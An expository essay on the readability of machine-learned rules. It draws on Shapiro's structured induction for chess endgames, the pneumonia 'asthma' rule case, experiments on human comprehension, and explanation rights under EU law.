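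Ratings like these are good evidence of whether people will accept a rule. Developers have reason to collect them, because an expert who finds a rule implausible may refuse to use it, however accurate it is. But a rating does not establish that the person can apply the rule, and it is a poor guide to whether the rule is right. For example, a faulty attribute gave one exact tree a path that allows a king to capture a protected rook. A chess player would reject that path, although it caused no errors. The same player might accept "if the black king is closer to the pawn than the white king, the game is drawn", which sounds sensible but is sometimes false.

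### Testing people on what they have read

Experiments that measure performance avoid this problem, and they show that people can use some rules that they could not have found. Michie describes an informal case. People who saw the chess positions as rows of numbers, such as 7, 6, 3, 7, 3, 8 for an illegal position, found no meaningful pattern in several hours. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst at Strathclyde University, found a complete and correct rule after two days of intensive work using any methods she liked.

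The rule is short. A position is illegal if the rook attacks the black king, if the two kings are next to each other, or if two pieces are on the same square. In the example, the rook on c7 attacks the black king on c8, so the position is illegal. A person who knows how the pieces move can apply the rule at once and see the reason for each part.

Muggleton and colleagues tested this difference between finding and using a rule in an experiment published in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, which can learn rules about relations between things, such as one car being in front of another, as well as the attributes of a single case. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from the training examples alone, but could apply it to new cases when given the definition the program had learned. It calls this result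 the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

The result is strong evidence that induced rules can give people an ability they did not have, at least for one concept. It does not extend to every symbolic rule, because the participants received a definition that people could understand. The 83-node chess trees are also symbolic, but they are not as easy to understand.

A later experiment found that machine-learned rules can also make people perform worse. Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, had people learn simple two-person games, some by themselves and some with the help of a machine-learned theory. Compared with people who learned by themselves, those given a theory did significantly better when it fell within what the study calls a "cognitive window" and significantly worse when it fell outside.

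The cognitive window derives from Michie's human window. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) explains both windows in terms of the resources needed to represent a program and to execute it. On its account, a theory does harm when learning it requires a person to search through more hypotheses than working memory can manage. A reader has to work out what a rule means, and a rule made of unfamiliar parts leaves many possibilities open. Working through them also takes time away from playing the game, which may be part of why unaided learners did better.

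This gives a practical reason to introduce concepts in a sensible order. The 2022 paper compares a person reusing a concept learned earlier to a program gaining a new named definition. Once a chess player has learned what it means for a pawn to run, a rule can use that single concept in place of a long description, which leaves less to search through.

Language models could also help the reader by putting a learned rule into ordinary prose. However, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concluded that explanations generated by language models do not yet suffice for teaching people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. This conclusion applies to models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. A prose explanation can also misdescribe a correct rule, a risk that a printed tree does not have, and a reader who sees only the explanation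 has no way to notice.

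## What is lost when people cannot read the rules

People read rules for different purposes. A programmer reads them to find mistakes, an operator to decide whether to trust the program in a particular case, a customer to dispute a refusal, and a student to learn the task. If a program gives good answers but nobody can read its rules, how much that matters depends on which of these people needs to read them.

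### Finding errors

In the 1990s, a group of researchers considered using a neural network to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to treat at home. A neural network computes its answers from numerical weights adjusted during training and contains no explicit rules. The group dropped the idea after reading a rule in a different program.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals and included 46 attributes, such as age, blood pH and whether the patient had asthma. About 11 percent had died. If a program could pick out patients with a very low risk of dying, doctors might treat them at home, where care is cheaper and more comfortable.

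*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one of the methods induced if-then rules. On one of the project's data sets, this method learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die.

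Suppose 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care, 11 in 100 other patients die with ordinary hospital care, and 25 in 100 asthma patients would die at home. Hospital records contain only the first two figures. A program trained on those records will treat asthma as a sign of low risk and recommend home treatment for some of the patients who most need a hospital.

Testing the program on more hospital records would not have revealed this mistake. The asthma patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so predicting a low risk for them counted as correct. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who described the rule-learning program in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), warned that they had to assume that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would do no worse at home. The asthma rule identified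 patients for whom this assumption was false.

The person who spotted the rule needed some medical knowledge but did not have to master the whole program. The rule sets in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules, so even the smallest was nearly twice the size of Beal's chess table. Nobody could have applied one to a new patient in their head. But a doctor could read the rules one at a time and object to any that looked wrong, so a set could be at least partly checked even though it was too large to understand as a whole.

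Neither of the two papers from the 1990s prints the asthma rule. The story comes from Rich Caruana, a member of the project, who published it about 20 years later.

#### The network's score

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network scored 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each attribute and adds up the results. The score is the chance that a program assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

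These figures match the results in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. That study used a second, smaller data set, which included patients treated at home, and predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. The gap probably exaggerates the network's advantage over logistic regression, which scored 0.83 with 800 training cases but only 0.77 with all 1,601. The researchers suspected that the way they had selected its variables caused the drop. A set of 35 induced rules, none of which included asthma, scored 0.85. The asthma rule therefore probably came from the first data set, on which the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

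#### Why the project did not use it

The researchers assumed that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had found it too. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers rejected the network because they did not know what else needed fixing. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk if pregnant women had also received especially good care.

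The network in the 1997 study had about 600 weights. No single weight represented the effect of asthma, because each input fed into eight intermediate units, which combined it with the other inputs. The researchers could still have changed the asthma entry in many records and watched how the predictions moved. That would probably have exposed the fault, and testing every attribute this way would take only 46 tests. But a fault that depends on two attributes together could lie in any of 1,035 pairs, and one that depends on three could lie in any of 15,180 sets. Someone would also have to judge whether each result made medical sense.

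The logistic regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but there the mistake was a single negative weight, which a person could set to zero or make positive. The project used logistic regression instead of the network.

#### What the rules had not revealed

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the data from the 1997 study with a newer kind of model. It adds up 56 terms, one for each attribute and ten for pairs of attributes, and a reader can view each term as a graph. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

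In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, Caruana said he believed the network of the 1990s had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. Reading one program can therefore reveal possible problems in another that learned from the same data, but it can't show that the other program has none.

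The graphs also exposed a fault in the records. For 91 percent of the patients, the heart rate was recorded as 0, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it, and no values were recorded between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered a patient's true rate of 80 would be using the model on a value that never occurred in training. Again, the test cases could not reveal this, because they recorded heart rate the same way.

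Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what people use it for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and for asthma patients that includes intensive care.

### Knowing when to override

Someone who works alongside a program has to decide when to overrule it. Suppose a program and an operator both answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The program gets 95 right and the operator 90, and on two questions both are wrong. They disagree on 11 questions, and the program is right on eight of them. The operator would get 95 right by always accepting the program's answer, but 98 if he could tell which three questions only he had right and overruled the program on those.

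The program's overall record can't help him find those three, because it is the same for all 11, but its reasons might. If he sees that the program relied on a temperature reading and knows that the sensor is broken, he has grounds to overrule it in that case alone.

Shapiro describes a case at the Hoogovens hot strip mill, a Dutch plant that rolled hot steel into thin strip. In 1975 the mill's productivity fell abruptly, soon after it installed a highly automated control system. After an 18-month study, investigators found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs. They therefore stood well back and stepped in only when something was clearly going wrong. By then it was late, and productivity dropped below that of plants with traditional controls.

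Shapiro does not describe these programs as induced rules, so the case is evidence about opacity, not induction. He took it from a 1982 account by Danny Kopec, which relied on a 1977 report, and he gives no figures for the drop. Technical faults in a new control system can also reduce output, and his short account doesn't separate their effect from that of the late interventions.

The investigators recommended displays that would help operators predict what the plant would do and understand the automation's decisions. They did not suggest that operators read the programs, and doing so would be little use to someone with a few seconds to act. Practice on a simulator might teach operators to anticipate a control system whose code they have never seen, so predicting the program may matter more for this purpose than reading it.

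Doctors have more time. Ambrosino and colleagues meant the pneumonia program for doctors who were unsure whether to treat a patient at home, and ideally wanted a model simple enough to work out on paper. A confident doctor would probably have ignored advice to send an asthma patient home, whether or not the program gave its reasons. An unsure doctor is more likely to consult the program and less able to tell when it is wrong. If he had worked it out on paper, he would at least have seen that the model treated asthma as lowering the patient's risk.

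Shapiro also expected professionals to refuse to use a program they could not question, even if they knew it outperformed them.

### Contesting a decision

People who are refused a loan or a contract usually don't see the program that assessed them. They may suspect that the company has the wrong data, that it applied its rules wrongly, or that the rules rest on unacceptable grounds. They can check the data with a copy of their record, but to check the other two suspicions they need some account of how the company got from the record to the decision.

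In Austria, a mobile phone operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found the agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people have a right to under EU data protection law.

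The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case, C-203/22, on February 27, 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but does not have to disclose its algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If a company claims that the information contains a trade secret, it must give the secret to a court or supervisory authority to assess, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

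This duty differs from a duty to use readable rules. A company could print every rule of an opaque program and still leave the customer unable to challenge the result. Another company might use a neural network and tell the customer which change in her record would have led to acceptance, such as one fewer late payment. She could compare that with her own papers, but she would have to trust the company's description of its network, and the description would cover only her case.

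With a decision tree, the path that led to the refusal can serve as the explanation. Suppose it reads:

```
if the customer has moved house in the past year
and the customer has no credit card
then refuse the contract
```

Suppose a company refuses phone contracts to people who have recently moved house. If customers can read that rule, someone who last moved three years ago can see that the company made a mistake, and someone who moved last month can argue that moving is a poor reason to refuse a contract. Neither can do so if the company keeps the rule secret, however easy it would be to read.

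Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a related right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, even if an employee makes the final decision. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organization must give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

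The Act may also treat hand-written and induced rules differently. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If so, a person refused by a simple hand-written program might have no right under Article 86, while a person refused by an induced tree with exactly the same rules would have one. (An expert system that draws its own inferences from hand-written rules may still count as AI.)

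### Learning from the system

Although the asthma rule was dangerous as a guide to whom to send home, it was useful evidence about intensive care. A hospital that read it might ask whether other high-risk patients would benefit from the same treatment, a question the network's accuracy score could not have prompted. The rule doesn't prove that intensive care lowered the risk of death for people with asthma, since they may also notice breathing trouble sooner and come to hospital earlier. Caruana and colleagues warn that even their readable model describes correlations, and that adding or removing attributes would change its graphs.

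Cooper and colleagues suggested in 1997 that doctors could learn from the smaller models. One of these models needed only nine attributes and ten numbers, and its error rate was within one percentage point of every other model's over the range they compared. They had already made a preliminary version on paper, but they did not test whether anyone learned from it. Experiments on reading rules have found that some rules help people and others make them perform worse.

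If a program gives only a probability, its users get answers without practice in the reasoning, and their own skill may fade. Cooper and colleagues had to assume that this would not happen to doctors when they estimated the benefits of their network in 2005. Doctors who can no longer judge the risk unaided will also find it harder to know when to overrule the program.

### Testing as a substitute for reading

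A patient may reasonably care more about surviving than about whether the doctor can read the program. Shapiro, who wanted readable systems, conceded that lives might be lost if people refused to use advanced automation. Where a complete table exists, as it does for Beal's 48 chess rules, testing can check every answer without anyone reading the rules.

The 2005 pneumonia study supports using the most accurate model available. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network would have treated 394 of the 686 test patients at home, while doctors had treated 280 at home. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that if every American emergency department had followed the network's advice, the savings would have been about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. Treating patients at home can also protect those with weak immune systems, for whom hospitals can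 be dangerous.

The five dire outcomes among the 394 patients are less reassuring than they look because hospitals had admitted 132 of these patients, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The published counts imply that three of the 132 had a dire outcome even with hospital care. On the other hand, the network would have admitted 18 patients whom doctors had treated at home, and three of those did badly. The researchers acknowledged that the estimate depends on assumptions about the patients for whom the network and the doctors disagreed.

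A trial can test such assumptions, and its results are much better evidence about safety than a doctor's opinion that the rules look sensible. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the program to a random selection of doctors and comparing how their patients fared with the patients of other doctors. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which using a different pneumonia model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

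But even a good trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose that 3 percent of 1,743 patients have asthma, so about 26 of them are in the half of the trial that uses the program. If the program sends all 26 home and their risk of death rises from 5 to 25 percent, about five more of them will die. With an overall death rate of 11 percent, about 96 patients in that half would die anyway, and chance could easily change that number by five. The researchers would probably miss the harm unless they looked at the asthma patients separately, and they would have little reason to do so unless someone had seen the rule.

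Detecting rare errors also takes very large tests. A program has to get about 3,000 cases in a row right before a tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, and this holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones. The eight pneumonia models of 1997 performed so similarly that Cooper and colleagues estimated it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any one of the others at a given threshold.

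### Readable rules that nobody can audit

Hand-written rules can be hard to audit too. An auditor who spent five minutes on each of XCON's 6,200 rules for configuring computers could read them all in about 13 weeks. But the rules also form more than 19 million pairs. Most pairs would never apply to the same order, but the auditor would have to find the ones that could and check them for conflicts. Because the rules changed often, much of the audit report would soon be out of date.

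The pneumonia rules show how interactions between rules can hide the effect of a rule that anyone can read. When rules that applied to the same patient disagreed, the program added up the strengths on each side and chose the side with the larger total. Suppose the asthma rule predicts survival with a strength of 0.9, a rule about age predicts survival with 0.8, and a rule about blood pressure predicts death with 0.95. The program predicts survival, by 1.7 to 0.95. If the auditor deletes the asthma rule, the program predicts death, by 0.95 to 0.8. But if another rule of strength 0.8 also predicts survival, the program still predicts survival after the deletion, by 1.6 to 0.95, and the patient may still be sent home.

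A hand-written system that combines weighted rules has the same problem. Its one advantage is that the auditor can ask whoever wrote a rule what it was for, provided that person is still available and remembers.

Readers can also miss errors in a clear model. The graph of risk against age in Caruana and colleagues' model jumps at 67 and again at 86. They suggested that retirement or a change in health insurance might explain the first jump, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an accident of the model. These guesses are sensible, but an intelligent reader can think of a reason for almost any curve, including a wrong one.

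The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors already knew. A mistake that agreed with their expectations would have been much harder to notice. For example, in the same model, cancer greatly increases the risk of dying from pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues accepted as medically plausible. Cancer probably does increase the risk, but some of the increase might come from decisions to limit treatment for patients who were already dying of cancer, and nothing in the graph would make a reader suspect this.

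## Structured induction as a way to keep rules readable

ID3 can produce a tree for the ending of king and pawn against king and rook that is right in every position but, in Michie's judgement, useless to a human reader. Shapiro's thesis describes how to get a more readable program from the same algorithm. An expert first divides the problem into parts, and ID3 then induces a small tree for each part instead of one large tree. Shapiro and Timothy Niblett worked on this method together in Edinburgh and called it structured induction.

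### Dividing the problem

The method borrows from ordinary programming practice, in which a programmer splits a large task into procedures and writes each one separately. It has five steps:

1. The expert names the attributes that matter most to the decision.
2. A programmer identifies the ones he can code directly. The expert breaks each of the others down into simpler attributes, and they continue until the programmer can code everything at the bottom.
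3. Starting at the bottom, ID3 induces a tree for each subproblem from examples that the expert supplies and classifies.
4. The expert tries out the tree on new examples. If the tree gets one wrong, ID3 adds it to the training set and builds another tree. If two examples clash, the expert corrects a wrong class or helps to change the attributes.
5. When the expert is satisfied, the tree gets a name and serves as a single attribute one level up.

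In the interviews Michie describes, the engineer shows the expert a position and asks what he needs to know about it to decide the result. His answers for a series of positions make a list of attributes, which soon stops growing. The expert usually can't explain how he combines them, so the engineer uses induction to work that out.

For the ending with the rook, Shapiro also set limits on size. No tree could use more than seven attributes, and the code for an attribute was supposed to fit on one screen. When the code for one attribute (whether Black can soon attack the pawn's promotion square) grew to 55 lines, he turned it into a subproblem with five attributes. The total rose to 61 lines, but the longest piece was 21 lines.

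### One tree and its commentary

In the ending with the rook, White is to move and has a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen. White wins unless Black can delay the promotion or capture the new queen. One way to capture it is a double attack, in which the rook checks the white king and also attacks the queen. White has to deal with the check, so the rook can take the queen next move.

Shapiro's tree for double attacks, with the attributes in plain English, looks like this. The "checking square" is the square from which the rook would make the double attack.

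```
if the white king is not on an edge, or is on a8 then
    no good double attack
else if the black king is in the rook's way then
    no good double attack
else if the new queen attacks the black king then
    no good double attack
else if only the black king controls the checking square then
    good double attack
else if only the white king controls the checking square then
    no good double attack
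else if the checking square is between the white king and the queen then
    no good double attack
else
    use the answer from the tree for follow-up threats
```

A chess player can see why most of these tests are there. For instance, if the new queen gives check, Black has no time for a check of his own. The last line calls another small tree, which decides whether Black can make good use of the threat.

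Suppose the white king is on g8, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4. If White promotes to a queen on a8, the rook gives check on d8, between the queen and the white king. If the queen captures the rook, the black king captures the queen, leaving only the two kings. If the white king moves out of check instead, the rook takes the queen. White can't win either way, and the tree reaches that answer at the fourth test, because the black king controls d8.

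The program can also print an explanation as it runs, a feature that Shapiro called self-commenting and credited to a proposal by Michie. Each attribute and each tree has a question in English attached to it, and each possible result has an answer. The program prints the question when it starts a test and the answer when it finishes. For this position the full log has 19 questions. The condensed version, slightly reworded, is much shorter:

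```
The black king controls the checking square.
The new queen does not attack the black king, the black king
is not in the rook's way, and the white king is on an edge
but not on a8.
Therefore Black has a good delay because of a double attack.
Therefore Black can delay the promotion.
Therefore White does not win.
```

This commentary comes from the tests the program used to decide the position, so it can't include a reason that the program didn't use. But people write the questions and answers, so the description of a faulty attribute can still be misleading.

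### King and pawn against king

Shapiro first tried the method on king and pawn against king with Black to move. Niblett was the expert, and a complete table supplied the correct classes. The finished top-level tree has six yes-or-no tests, and White wins if the answer to any of them is yes. Five of the tests are induced trees for parts of Niblett's earlier strategy, such as whether the pawn can run.

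The sixth test was necessary because the subproblems interact. In one position, Black can stop the pawn from running by moving his king to the g-file, or keep the white king from a winning square by moving to h6. Neither threat wins for White separately, so both trees return "no". But Black has only one move and can't stop both threats. Shapiro added an attribute for positions like this. He could easily have missed the need for it without a complete table to expose the clashes.

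This work took about six person-weeks, and at least half of that was spent on special cases in two of the subproblems. Changing an attribute to remove one clash often caused others. Shapiro still thought this was much faster than conventional programming, which could take several months for the same ending.

For comparison, he gave ID3 the attributes from all the subproblems at once and varied its settings to produce 128 unstructured trees. Every tree, structured or not, was correct in all 83,622 positions.

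| Method | Mean time per position (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Look-up table | 4.5 |
| Best unstructured tree | 13.9 |
| Structured tree | 19.11 |
| Average unstructured tree | 23.9 |
| Worst unstructured tree | 32.9 |

The structured tree was therefore about 20 percent faster than the average unstructured one, so dividing the problem did not have to slow the program. But someone who cared only about speed could have generated several unstructured trees and kept the fastest. On Shapiro's measure of time multiplied by memory, 36 of the 128 unstructured trees scored better than the structured tree. At that rate, a batch of ten would include at least one such tree about 96 percent of the time. Each took around 140 seconds to produce, so ten would have taken less than half an hour.

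The longest tree for this ending had ten tests, three more than Shapiro allowed in the ending with the rook, and he thought these trees were less readable than the later ones. When an attribute gave the wrong result in some position, the developers often patched its code to fix that one failure, which left attributes he called "cumbersome and internally opaque". A limit on the number of tests can't prevent this by itself, because the complexity moves from the tree into the attributes.

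Special cases also made the trees longer. Without two attributes that dealt with rare positions, the tree for whether the pawn can run would have had 13 nodes instead of 17 and would still have been right 99.998 percent of the time. Shapiro suggested that for harder problems it might be better to accept a few errors and keep the rules simple.

### King and pawn against king and rook

In the harder ending, Shapiro had no complete table while he was building the rules. He made the first version with Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, two graduate students at the University of Illinois, and none of the three was a strong player. The chess master Danny Kopec then supplied groups of positions that he hoped would break the program, and these exposed 23 bugs. Shapiro saved the program at four stages and tested all four versions once the table was ready.

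| Stage | Examples supplied so far | Positions wrong, out of 209,718 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 | 4 person-weeks |
| 2 | 181 | 227 | – |
| 3 | 261 | 69 | – |
| 4 | 364 | 15 | 10 person-weeks |

The program was 99.085 percent correct after four person-weeks, and removing most of the remaining errors took another six. These figures exclude the time Shapiro spent building his induction tools.

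Shapiro corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours, using the commentary to see which attribute had gone wrong in each position. Similarly subtle errors had earlier taken about 20 times as long. This is good evidence that the commentary helped, though the complete table may also have helped because it listed every position that was wrong. Shapiro also knew the code well, so a programmer new to it might have needed much longer.

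The induced rules also exposed a mistake in the table. In one position the white king is on a3, the pawn on a7, the black king on a1 and the black rook on b8. The pawn can capture the rook and promote, and the table listed this as a win for White. But a new queen or rook on b8 leaves Black with no legal move, which is a draw by stalemate, and a bishop or knight is not enough to force checkmate. Whoever wrote the program for the table had assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting to a different piece.

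Another student at Illinois, Robert Reinke, later used the method to build rules for the same ending with the pawn on b7, again without a table. His rules were 94.8 percent correct. Shapiro thought this confirmed that other people could use the method, and to some extent it did, but the rules got about 10,700 positions wrong, over five times as many as Shapiro's first version for the pawn on a7. Without a table, Reinke could not have known how many errors remained.

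#### Running costs

The final program for the pawn on a7 had nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in total. Shapiro also produced 50 unstructured trees from the same basic attributes, and they averaged about 96 nodes. These were all fully correct too, and their running time multiplied by memory was 15.5 percent lower on average. In the simpler ending, the structured tree had been about 23 percent lower than the average unstructured tree on the same measure, so the two experiments don't show that structure consistently increases or reduces the use of time and memory.

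Some of the extra computation came from inducing each tree separately. The tree for positions where White is in check tests whether White can safely capture the rook. This test is useful if the subproblem stands alone, but the top-level tree has already handled every such capture. The program therefore repeats the test for 34,062 positions, and the test never determines how any of them is classified.

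The order of the tests was also inefficient. The delay tree first tests for a threat of checkmate, which settles only 821 of the 188,327 positions that reach it. A later test, for whether a check on the white king gives Black a useful delay, settles 32,698. Shapiro pointed out that reordering the tests would make this tree faster without changing any answers, so at least some of the 15.5 percent was not needed for readability.

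#### Numbers of examples

ID3 needed 61 examples to rebuild the structured solution but 175 to build a correct unstructured tree. To find out how much the structure contributed, Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without it. The resulting 66 trees were right in 72.1 percent of positions on average, not much better than the 62 percent achieved by always answering "won".

He also expressed the difference in bits. With 62 percent of positions won, the uncertainty about a random position's outcome is 0.959 bits. The trees trained without the structure removed 0.151 bits of it on average, while the structured solution removed all of it. He attributed the other 0.808 bits, or 84 percent of the total, to the way the experts had divided the problem.

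The 84 percent probably overstates how much structure helps in general. The 61 examples were enough for trees with at most seven attributes each, so it isn't surprising that they were too few for one tree with 36. Shapiro acknowledged that ID3 itself may do worse when it has more attributes to choose from.

Comparing the 61 examples with the 175 also doesn't show how much work the experts saved. People supplied 364 examples, including 39 duplicates, before the structured rules were nearly correct, and only 61 of these turned out to be necessary. ID3 picked the 175 automatically from a list of all 3,196 distinct descriptions, whose classes came from the table. If a complete table is available, the unstructured method can need more examples and still take less of an expert's time.

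### Right answers for the wrong reasons

While debugging the top-level tree, Shapiro noticed that the program gave the right answer for the wrong reason in two positions where White was already checkmated. In one, the white king is on a8 behind its own pawn on a7, with the black king on c7 and the black rook on h8. The program correctly answered that White does not win, but its reason was that the king on a8 delays the promotion. In the other, the white king is on a1, the black king on a3 and the black rook on h1. Here the program's reason was that White has to get out of check before promoting, which is impossible in checkmate.

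ID3 left the checkmate attribute out of the tree because the other attributes already separated the two classes. Adding examples of checkmate would not have helped, because ID3 looks for a tree that gives the right classes, and the existing tree already did.

The experts did not mind at first, because they don't usually look for checkmate in an ending like this. But the mistake could matter if somebody reused the rules. The program puts draws and losses in the same class, "not won", but a version that had to tell them apart could not treat a checkmate as an ordinary delay, since many delays lead only to a draw.

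Shapiro suggested letting the expert constrain the tree, for example by requiring it to include the checkmate attribute, but his own program could not do this. Another option is to ask the expert for a reason along with each class, so that "not won because of checkmate" and "not won because of a delay" would be different classes. ID3 would then need an attribute that separates them. This would make more work for the expert, but it would test whether the tree gives the right reason for an answer, which a count of correct answers can't.

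### How strong the evidence for readability is

Shapiro checked every position, so the evidence that the structured trees were correct is excellent, but the evidence that people could understand them is much weaker. Shapiro himself rated how understandable the trees were, giving "poor" to the unstructured trees, "good" to the structured trees for the simpler ending, and "excellent" to those for the harder ending. Kopec found the commentary helpful, but he had helped to debug the rules and so had an advantage over a new reader.

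Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the program felt it understood the ending better than they did at every level. This suggests the explanations were good, but he doesn't say how many specialists there were or give any measure of what they learned.

The thesis ends with an English version of the rules, which Shapiro thought could serve as a training manual. This version contains a serious error in the rule for whether Black can soon attack the promotion square. In the tree, the answer is yes if the black king is not in the rook's way and any one of four other conditions holds. The manual joins all four with "and". One requires the black king to be on the a-file and another requires it to be on the eighth rank, so only a king on a8 could satisfy both. A reader who followed the manual would answer no in nearly all of the 27,677 positions where the program answers yes.

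Shapiro called the manual a fairly faithful free-hand translation of the program, so a person probably made the mistake, although Michie later wrote that the machine had produced the English. A student who used this rule would soon have noticed that it didn't work, so it seems nobody tried to learn the ending from the manual before the thesis was finished.

The unstructured trees used the attributes that Shapiro and the experts had developed for the structured subproblems, and Shapiro wrote that he did not know how he would have attempted an unstructured solution otherwise. The experiments therefore don't measure how much effort an independent unstructured solution would take. The shared attributes are an advantage for comparing readability, though. If one group of chess players had studied the structured trees and another an unstructured tree, any difference in their scores on new positions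 would have come mainly from the arrangement of the tests and the names of the subproblems.

### Concepts proposed by machines

Structured induction needs a lot of an expert's time, which Michie thought was the main reason academic researchers neglected it. Companies could contract for a set number of hours each month, but universities could not. By 1995 some commercial systems had a hundred or more small trees. One of them, which guided Swedish administrators through value-added tax, had more than 150 modules and about 3,000 rules, or some 20 per module. The director of the company that built it described large savings in training but mentioned no test of whether users understood the rules.

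If experts' time is scarce, a program could propose the intermediate concepts and leave the expert to judge them. *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction* (Muggleton, 1987) describes an interactive program that does this. Its main achievement was reorganizing a large set of rules for the same ending, with the pawn on a7 against the rook. The chess expert Ivan Bratko reviewed the new concepts and found them meaningful. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, and Bratko already knew the problem well, having suggested the condensed form of Shapiro's commentary.

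A new concept can make rules shorter without making them easier to read. For example, a program given only the relations "mother" and "father" needs four rules to define a grandparent: the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. If it adds a concept that covers both mothers and fathers, one rule is enough. But if it labels the new concept "p1", the rule becomes "a grandparent is a p1 of a p1", and the reader has to work out that p1 means parent.

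In 2018, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues compared how well readers understood logic programs with and without invented concepts. They found that comprehension depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained anonymous names. This supports the step in structured induction where the expert names each finished tree, and the evidence comes from readers rather than the people who built the rules. It does not show how much names would help with a chess program of nine linked trees.

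Language models can suggest concepts and names for them, so they could take over some of the expert's work in dividing a problem. The names would probably sound natural, which is useful only if they are accurate. Suppose a model proposes an attribute called "the black king controls the checking square", but the code ignores cases where the white king controls it too. The name is easy to read, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it. An expert could catch this by classifying some positions from the name alone and comparing the answers with the code's output.

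Even if the names are accurate, readers might not learn to use the rules. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) did not find language models' explanations good enough for teaching, but proposing concepts is a different task and needs its own test. Two groups of readers could study the same rules, one with the proposed concepts and one without, and then classify new cases.

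## Whether higher accuracy requires less readable rules

In the chess endings Shapiro studied, the structured and unstructured trees all gave the right answer in every position. Making the rules easier to follow did not reduce accuracy, though it took more of an expert's time and sometimes made the program slower. The question is harder to settle for loan decisions and diagnoses, because nobody has a complete table of right answers and it is always possible that a more complicated program could do a little better. Many people who build such programs assume that readable rules must be less accurate.

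### The argument for a trade-off

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, give the usual reason for assuming that higher accuracy requires less readable rules. People can read decision trees, rule lists and linear formulas of reasonable size because these forms express only a narrow set of relations between the attributes and the answer. A neural network can approximate any continuous relation over a bounded range, but nobody can read it. If the best classifier for a task can't be expressed in a readable form, anyone who insists on readable rules has to accept a less accurate one.

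In symbols, let *A* be the set of all classifiers, *R* the readable ones, and err(*f*) the share of future cases that classifier *f* gets wrong. Since *R* is part of *A*,

$$\min_{f \in A} \text{err}(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in R} \text{err}(f)$$

The best readable classifier is never more accurate than the best classifier of any kind, but it may be just as accurate. For example, a tree with two tests is always right about whether a black king can capture a rook, so no network could be more accurate.

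The inequality also compares the best classifiers that exist, whereas an algorithm has to pick one using a limited sample. Suppose 60 percent of the cases in some group belong to the class "yes", and no attribute helps predict which ones. A tree that puts the whole group in one leaf and predicts "yes" is wrong 40 percent of the time. A larger tree might use irrelevant attributes to split the group into sets of three training cases and predict the majority class in each set. The larger tree is wrong on only 24 percent of the training cases, but it is wrong on 47 percent of new cases because about 35 percent of the sets happen to have a "no" majority.

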